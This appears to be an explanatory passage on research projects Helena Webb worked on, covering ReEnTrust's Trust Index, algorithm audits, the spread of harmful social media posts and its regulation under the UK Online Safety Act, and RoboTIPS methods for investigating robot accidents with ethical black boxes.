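ReEnTrust, the follow-on project, ran from December 2018 to May 2021 and aimed to rebuild users' trust in algorithms. According to the University of Oxford's *ReEnTrust* page, the team planned for the mediation tool to let users criticise a platform's algorithms, with AI helping each side to explain its views and suggest compromises. The team also planned to devise a method for producing a "trust index", so that users could easily judge how far to trust a platform.

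Researchers at Nottingham held three-hour workshops with people aged 16 to 25 and people over 65, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEnTrust Research Update*. The mediation tool got as far as prototypes, which the monthly responsible-innovation workshops helped to revise. *Peeling back the surface*, Horizon's account of the project written after it ended, covers the workshops, the Trust Index and an animated video called "Algorithms and Us", but mentions no finished tool.

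The Trust Index changed during its development. *Developing a measure of online wellbeing and user trust* (Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a three-part questionnaire about how important trust is to the user, how trusting they are, and how they respond to particular features of online services. Researchers can use it to study who trusts what they find online. It does not rate platforms, so users can't rely on it to judge which ones deserve trust. Webb is not an author of that paper.

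*An Exploration of how Trust Online Relates to Psychological and Subjective Wellbeing*, by Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, reports a later survey that used the questionnaire with 260 internet users. Trust mattered to the respondents, but their actual level of trust was quite low. Just over half of them had a postgraduate qualification, a weakness the survey shares with the allocation experiment.

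Another paper from the project reports on discussions with people aged 13 to 17. They wanted to know what data platforms collect, who uses it and why. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEntrust project* page, the participants saw transparency as an important first principle but also wanted more control over their information, and regulation to keep transparency meaningful.

### Whether trust is the right goal

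Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. People may refuse to use a sound system or depend on a faulty one. Low trust is a problem only in the first case, and a campaign that raised trust would make the second case worse.

ReEnTrust's *Policy Briefs* document, which does not name Webb, says that businesses must make sure the public trusts their algorithms if they are to benefit from the algorithms' "marketing and economic potential". This explains why a company would want trust but gives users no reason to trust it. The brief's main recommendation is much better. It would require a regulator or an accredited third party to certify any algorithm with a significant impact on people, which would give them some grounds for trust.

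Knowles and Richards (2024), in *ACM Techbrief*, argue that AI in workplaces and everyday life should be trusted as well as trustworthy. Their argument has merit, since a reliable medical tool does no good if patients refuse it. But some refusals are reasonable. Ito-Jaeger and colleagues cite a study of people who had experienced depression. Most saw the benefit of an algorithm that detects depression from social media posts but would not consent to it, because they thought the privacy risks were greater. Reassurance would not have answered their objection, but changing how the system handled data might have.

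Evidence also suggests that people trust automated systems too much. Dowthwaite and colleagues cite an experiment in which even experts accepted plausible but incorrect recommendations from a machine-learning system, and more information about the system did not help. In another, people relied on an automated adviser for ethical decisions even after hearing negative information about it. Both results count against treating trust as a goal in itself. A better aim is for people's trust to depend on how trustworthy a system is, which requires a way to measure trustworthiness separately from trust.

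In *Measurable Trust*, Palazzolo, Stahl and Webb (2024) propose investigating whether a "trustworthiness score" for AI systems is feasible. The score would be globally accepted but specific to a context. It would draw on expert assessments, ethical considerations and users' behaviour, such as whether they accept a system's output and how confident they are.

*Measurable Trust* proposes a study that would combine behavioural measures with expert assessments. Including the behavioural measures is a mistake, at least for measuring trustworthiness. Acceptance and confidence show that people trust a system, and a persuasive but unreliable one could score well on both. The expert assessments would have to correct for this, so it would be simpler to report them separately, and the study's design can still be changed. Smith (2024), in *Letting Go of the Numbers*, distinguishes trust, which is personal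 and changeable and so hard to measure, from dependability, which researchers can test in the setting where people use the system.

### Algorithm audits

An algorithm audit is one way to check trustworthiness without asking users how they feel. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, describes three kinds of audit.

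A governance audit examines an organisation's policies and documents, including whether staff scrutinise an algorithm's recommendations or just accept them. An empirical audit compares an algorithm's inputs with its outputs. For example, the news organisation ProPublica compared the predictions of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, with what happened over two years, and reported racial bias. Britain's advertising regulator created simulated users to find out whether children were seeing gambling adverts. A technical audit examines the data, code or method itself, which takes more time and requires much more access. It can also explain a fault, whereas an empirical audit generally shows only that one exists.

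All audits have limits. Nobody can test every possible input, and a company may retrain its model weekly or daily, so an audit's results can soon be out of date. Academics and charities often can't get access to the systems at all. Recorded evidence of what a system did, such as the log from a robot's ethical black box, would help with some of these problems. In 2022 there were also few agreed standards outside heavily regulated fields such as health and aviation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that without such standards an audit can offer advice but not assurance.

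In 2022, UK regulators could already inspect algorithms during investigations, but the forum was still asking when audits should be compulsory. EU law has gone further. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms to have an independent audit at least once a year. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for conformity assessments, which check high-risk systems against the law's requirements.

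Webb does not appear to have audited a deployed algorithm. No title on the University of Oxford list of her publications, which runs to 2023, describes such an audit. The list does include a 2019 report on algorithmic accountability that she co-wrote for the European Parliament. The closest her projects came to an audit was an early UnBias plan to test real search engines and recommender systems as "black boxes", using simulated users. The allocation experiment used real students' ratings, but the researchers wrote the algorithms themselves and already knew how they worked.

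### Choosing the standard for an audit

The experiment is still useful to auditors, because any audit must first settle how to measure fairness. If a university used A3, an auditor could confirm that the university had documented its decision, that the total utility was 213 and that the code implemented the rule correctly. None of this would establish that the allocation was fair, since A3 is the best of the five allocations by total utility but far worse than A5 by total distance.

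An auditor could use the UnBias method to find out which standard people would apply. The auditor would run several algorithms on the same data, show people the results, and ask them to choose one and explain why. The discussion might also reveal that the auditor was measuring the wrong thing. Several UnBias participants cared about a student's merit or suitability for a topic, and no calculation from the ratings would have shown that.

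The method does not determine which standard is right, because a majority may favour a rule that disadvantages other people. The paper does not report whether any of the 39 participants were among the 34 students. An auditor would need to include the people who stand to lose and explain the options well enough for them to object.

The answers may not carry over to other uses either. Webb and colleagues conclude that regulators should set requirements for each application area, because participants' judgements depended so heavily on context. *Fair navigation planning* (2020), which Webb wrote with Martim Brandao, Jirotka and Paul Luff, considers another area, designing fairness into mobile robots. A robot's route can determine whom it reaches first, and a delay may matter much more than an unwanted coursework topic. People who are content to maximise total happiness among students might well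 want to protect the worst-off person when a robot is delivering medicine.

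## Responding to harm from social media posts and robots

Two of the projects Webb worked on at Oxford dealt with harm that has already begun. The Digital Wildfire team studied harmful posts that spread faster than anyone can check them. The RoboTIPS team developed a way to investigate accidents involving robots.

### How harmful posts spread

The term "digital wildfire" comes from a 2013 World Economic Forum report. It means the rapid spread of misleading or provocative information online, with serious consequences. After the Boston Marathon bombing that year, for example, people on Twitter and Reddit wrongly identified a missing student as one of the bombers. News organisations repeated the claim, and attention turned to his family.

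*Digital Wildfires* (Webb, Burnap and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on how harmful posts spread. Links and hashtags helped to predict whether people would retweet a post, and quick early reactions were a sign that it would go viral. In some models, users share a post only once enough of their friends have. When a user is just short of that number, one more friend's share can raise the chance that they pass the post on from almost zero to almost certain. This makes it hard to tell early on which posts need a response. The same factors apply to true posts, so they can't be used to tell a false rumour from breaking news.

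Rumours on Twitter during the English riots of 2011 tended to follow the same course. Someone tweeted, for instance, that a mob was attacking Birmingham Children's Hospital. Followers retweeted the claim, sometimes adding supposed evidence. Others then challenged it, and a consensus began to form. Even when the consensus was that the rumour was false, latecomers could find the original tweet and start sharing it again.

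Cowen (2013), in *Digital wildfires*, was less worried, because social media users correct mistakes quickly. One of his examples was a false report from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. The report knocked 145 points off the Dow Jones share index, which then recovered. The riot rumours partly support him, since users did challenge them. But a correction can come too late for people who have already acted. After the earthquake in Haiti, volunteers used social media posts to map damaged buildings. The map helped rescuers find survivors, but errors in it also sent aid to the wrong places.

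### Law, platforms and users

The law usually acts after a post has spread, and against only a few of the people who shared it. British courts jailed two people for menacing messages to the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez, but most abuse never leads to a jail sentence. Prosecuting specific offences such as threats leaves most speech alone, but laws against false information are riskier because the state decides what is false. In 2015, China imprisoned social media users over posts about its falling stock market.

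Governments can also block a whole platform temporarily, as Turkey did with Twitter and YouTube after a hostage crisis in 2015. David Cameron, then prime minister, raised a similar idea after the 2011 riots. Later research found that people had used Twitter overwhelmingly for more positive purposes, including organising volunteers to clean up. A block would have stopped the rumours, but also these messages and the corrections to the rumours.

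Platforms can remove individual posts, but they have relied on users to report most harmful content, and a post can keep spreading until the platform makes a decision. Automated filters are quicker but may misread a post's meaning. In *A Study of Cyber Hate on Twitter*, Procter, Webb and colleagues (2019) analysed a newspaper columnist's tweet that ginger babies were much harder to love than others. The tweet contains no word that is offensive in itself, so a filter that looked only for slurs would let it through. A stricter filter would also remove more jokes and quotations.

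Employers and schools have social media policies too, though these mostly protect the institution's own reputation. Users can also respond themselves. They can reply within seconds without removing anything, so this response restricts free speech the least. However, one account, "Racists Getting Fired", encouraged people to identify posters in real life and get them sacked. A crowd can easily target the wrong person or punish a minor offence severely, and the person targeted has nowhere to appeal.

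### What a panel of experts expected

In a Delphi study, researchers question the same experts several times and show them a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The experts stay anonymous so they can disagree with their employers. Researchers use a policy Delphi to find the range of opinion, not to produce agreement.

For *Forecasting the governance of harmful social media communications* (2020), Edwards, Webb and colleagues approached 56 people from law, social media companies, research, and institutions such as schools and the police. In the first round, 19 participants answered open questions about digital wildfires and how to control them. In the second, 17 rated possible measures for technical and political feasibility, and in the third, 13 judged how likely five future scenarios were.

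A majority of the panel considered only two measures feasible on both counts: education and public campaigns to get users to regulate themselves, and report or "panic" buttons that bring in a platform's staff. The panel predicted, but did not recommend, that liberal democracies would rely more on users' resilience than on enforcement and would tolerate continuing harm to vulnerable groups to keep social media open.

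Panellists disagreed about whether "digital wildfire" was a useful term. One lawyer objected that it implied content was "out of control" and could help justify unnecessary regulation. Many panellists preferred to talk about specific offences such as defamation, though some pointed out that not all harm is or should be illegal.

Edwards and colleagues themselves favoured the minority view that the best prospect was "disruption", which means making harmful posts harder to publish or spread, for example by delaying shares from flagged accounts. They wanted people to keep retraining the software that identifies such posts, with democratic oversight of the whole system. Their reasons are useful, but the panel's ratings don't support them very well. A panel of thirteen people also can't establish what is feasible, and the study was not designed to represent a wider population.

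### Replies to hateful posts

If governments are going to depend on users, it matters whether users' replies do any good. Procter and colleagues collected 100 Twitter threads from each of three accounts that exposed sexist, racist and homophobic posts. Four people labelled the replies as support, disagreement, insults and so on, and the researchers dropped labels on which fewer than 75% agreed. They then used linear regression to relate the number of replies of each type to the thread's length, which they treated as a proxy for its potential for harm.

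Threads with more counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) were longer. But for a given number of these replies, threads were shorter when more people had posted them. Procter and colleagues concluded that arguments from a few people prolong a thread, while objections from many people shorten it. They advised accounts that expose hateful posts to gain more followers and get them to join in.

The regression doesn't support that advice. A newcomer who posts one disagreeing reply adds to three counts at once, so the three coefficients have to be added together.

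| Predicted change in thread length (posts) | Sexist | Racist | Homophobic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more disagreeing reply | +4.64 | +1.62 | +1.44 |
| One more person posting counter-speech | −7.51 | −2.31 | −1.42 |
| One more participant of any kind | +2.87 | +1.69 | +0.64 |
| All three together, rounded | 0 | +1 | +0.7 |

The newcomer doesn't shorten the thread in any of the three groups. Their own reply counts as one post, so the rest of a sexist thread would be about one post shorter, but the rest of a racist thread would stay the same length. The first two coefficients for racist threads are also only 1.6 and 1.8 times their standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

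Thread length is also a doubtful measure of harm. A long thread in which dozens of people defend the target may do less damage than a short one in which everyone agrees with the abuse. And the regression shows only an association, so people may behave differently in threads that were going to be long anyway.

The team also trained software to recognise counter-speech. It had only 48 examples of disagreement or insult, and it correctly identified six of them. The labels in the regression went through the same filter, so those results are probably based on few examples too.

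### The Online Safety Act

The panel doubted that enforcement would be the main response, but the UK has since moved towards it. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must assess the risk of illegal content on their services. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) lists further duties. Platforms must take measures to prevent people from encountering "priority" illegal content, minimise how long it stays online and remove illegal content quickly. They must also let users report illegal content and make complaints.

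Ofcom, the communications regulator, published its first codes of practice in December 2024. They include more than 40 measures covering harms such as terrorism, hate and fraud, according to Ofcom's *Time for tech firms to act* (2024). Separate codes to protect children came into force in July 2025 (White & Case, *UK Online Safety Act*). Following the codes is a recognised way for a platform to meet its duties, though not the only one (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Ofcom also monitors individual companies. In October 2026 it announced that X, formerly Twitter, had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content flagged by users (Ofcom, 2026).

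The newest measures come closest to addressing digital wildfires. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that platforms prepare a protocol for a crisis, which it defines as an "extraordinary situation in which there is a serious threat to public safety". Ofcom's *Stopping illegal content going viral in a crisis* (2026) gives the riots after the 2024 Southport murders as an example. Platforms should set up a temporary response team as soon as possible, and large ones should give the police a dedicated way to contact them. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* advised services covered by the measures to have a protocol in place before 2 November 2026.

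A prepared team should be quicker than a queue of user reports. But it will have little time to judge each post, and a company that fears a penalty has a reason to remove lawful posts when it is unsure. The crisis measures limit this risk by covering only illegal content and content harmful to children, so they don't apply to a lawful false rumour that poses no particular danger to children, even if it spreads very fast.

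Platforms should also analyse their response after every crisis and keep a record that Ofcom can demand. RoboTIPS proposed a similar way of learning from harm involving robots.

### Investigating robot accidents

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle, Webb and three co-authors set out a draft framework for investigating accidents with social robots. They use "social robot" broadly, for any robot that works among people, including care robots, smart toys and self-driving cars. They expect these robots to have more accidents than factory robots, which mostly operate inside safety cages and have trained operators. A care robot, for example, shares a cluttered home with somebody who may be frail and has had no training. The researchers also count psychological harm, such as a user coming to believe that the robot cares about them.

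The framework borrows three questions from aviation and healthcare. What happened? Why did it happen? What must change to stop it happening again?

Investigators of major aviation accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish a pilot or pursue a legal claim, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. Separating learning from blame matters for robots because the person nearest the machine can be blamed for a fault in its design. But someone injured by a robot may need compensation, which a safety investigation won't provide. A separate process would have to decide who is liable, and it would probably need much of the same evidence.

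Some of that evidence would come from an ethical black box, a recorder like an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield and Jirotka had proposed it in 2017, and gave it the name because, in their view, it would be unethical not to have one. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the box would record:

- sensor data, including compressed camera images, sound and touches on the screen
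- commands to the motors and the positions of the joints
- what the robot said and displayed
- battery level, internet connection and location
- the main decisions made by the robot's software, and ideally its transcription of spoken commands

Every entry has a time and date, and new data overwrites the oldest. Aircraft recorders keep roughly the last day of data, while some car recorders keep only 30 seconds.

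Investigators use why-because analysis, a method developed by Peter Ladkin and colleagues, to find out why an accident happened. They establish the facts from witnesses, the recorder and physical evidence, and then draw a graph that traces the accident back through its causes, including things that should have happened but didn't. Each link must pass a counterfactual test, in which A counts as a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A.

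### Rose's fall

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, climbs on a chair to reach a high cupboard and falls. The robot is supposed to call for help but raises no alarm. A neighbour eventually finds her on the floor, and a paramedic notices the robot wandering around the flat.

The investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the manager of the retirement complex and the cleaner, who wipes the robot with disinfectant every week under the complex's rules. The black box shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home hub, which links the flat's equipment, on and off for 24 hours. The connection was down when Rose fell. The robot had asked aloud for help with the problem several times, but Rose probably didn't understand the requests.

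The graph shows the fall, which the robot did not cause, and the missing alarm as two accidents. For the missing alarm, the investigators trace four ways the robot could have detected the fall.

| Route to an alarm | Why it failed | Role of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Rose calls out | She was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away | Without the hub, the robot probably had no data on where she was |
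| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | They worked together with data sent through the hub |
| Rose uses her alarm bracelet | She had forgotten to put it on | Its signal also went through the hub |
| Sensors around the flat detect the fall | Their data never reached the robot | The data went through the hub |

The robot could not have passed on the alarm without the hub, even if it had been close enough to hear Rose or its own sensors had worked. The four apparent safeguards therefore all depended on the hub.

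Under the counterfactual test, neither the damaged sensors nor Rose's unworn bracelet counts as a cause of the second accident, because fixing either one would still not have produced an alarm. The lost connection probably does count as a cause. But the damaged sensors could prevent an alarm next time, when the hub may be working. Investigators should therefore use the test to explain this accident, but not to decide which faults are worth fixing.

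The six recommendations do cover the other faults. In order of priority, the team would:

1. give the robot a backup connection through the mobile phone network
2. have it report connection failures to an engineer instead of to Rose
3. let the hub make emergency calls by landline, so that the bracelet doesn't depend on the robot
4. fit more sensitive microphones
5. have the robot remind Rose to wear her bracelet
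6. tell the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot

The last of these is too simple because the complex requires disinfectant for infection control. It would need another safe way to clean the robot, or a robot that can withstand disinfectant.

The case explains the method well, but it can't show that the method works, because the researchers invented both the accident and the evidence and made sure the evidence was there to find.

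### Privacy, makers and investigators

The box that helped Rose's investigators would also have recorded a day of her home life, including her neighbour and the cleaner. Winfield and colleagues include privacy violations among the harms robots can cause, but set no rules on who may read the recordings or when. Overwriting old data helps, as would keeping images and sound only from around the time of a suspected fall. But a robot that fails to detect a fall, as Rose's did, would not keep the recordings of it. A log of connections, movements and decisions would have been enough to reveal the hub problem, so it would be sensible to start with that and require a specific reason for recording images or sound.

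Robot makers might not cooperate either, since a maker that expects to be sued has a good reason to withhold its logs. Without a recorder or a duty to share data, Rose's family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Investigators of self-driving car crashes have already needed manufacturers' help to get data from proprietary loggers. Winfield and colleagues hope that robot makers will share safety lessons as airlines do, but in aviation, international agreements and national investigators support that sharing.

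The proposed investigation team would have three independent members, plus a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and one of the manufacturer's senior engineers. The manager and the engineer know things that the others need, but in Rose's case they would represent the organisation whose cleaning rules damaged the robot and the company that designed it. It would be better if they gave evidence and technical advice but had no say in the conclusions.

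In 2020 nobody in Britain had the job of investigating accidents with social robots. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, and the Health and Safety Executive could receive reports from a care home, but Webb and her co-authors doubted that either had the expertise to investigate them. They suggested that such regulators set up specialist branches and record near misses as well as accidents. Keeping these records seems a reasonable place to start, since even a simple count would show how large a branch was needed.

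### The mock accidents

RoboTIPS planned three staged accidents, one each with a care robot, a toy or educational robot, and a self-driving vehicle. A 2021 study with Webb as lead author used role play and human witnesses in a virtual accident. The project's researchers published a draft open standard for the black box in 2022.

A later trial used an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The Webb cited here is Nicola Webb, not Helena Webb.

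In February 2024, volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory acted out a day in a warehouse. Paul, who is wearing an exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone against his manager's advice. The exoskeleton loses power, and a box hits him in the face. Two investigators, who had not seen the role-play or read the scenario, inspected the scene, interviewed the people involved and examined the black box data.

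The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton at the time, but a fault had stopped it from capturing muscle sensor data. They were much more confident about the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when Paul was hurt. They correctly blamed a power failure, which the organisers had staged. Their recommendations included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton from freezing under load, and a rule that workers must obey an instruction to stop.

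The zeros could equally mean a power loss or a failure of the recorder itself, so Winfield and colleagues recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to the recorder. The log alone therefore could not have established the power loss, although they call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of it. The investigators also had other evidence, including Paul's account that the exoskeleton stopped responding.

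The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted software to display or replay it. Afterwards they thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions. They also saw a risk in doing so, since a log can be persuasive even though it is incomplete.

The trial shows that outsiders can use a black box to identify a fault they were not told about. It is weaker evidence of how much the box helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 framework, and the exoskeleton's maker helped throughout, advantages that investigators of a real accident may not have.
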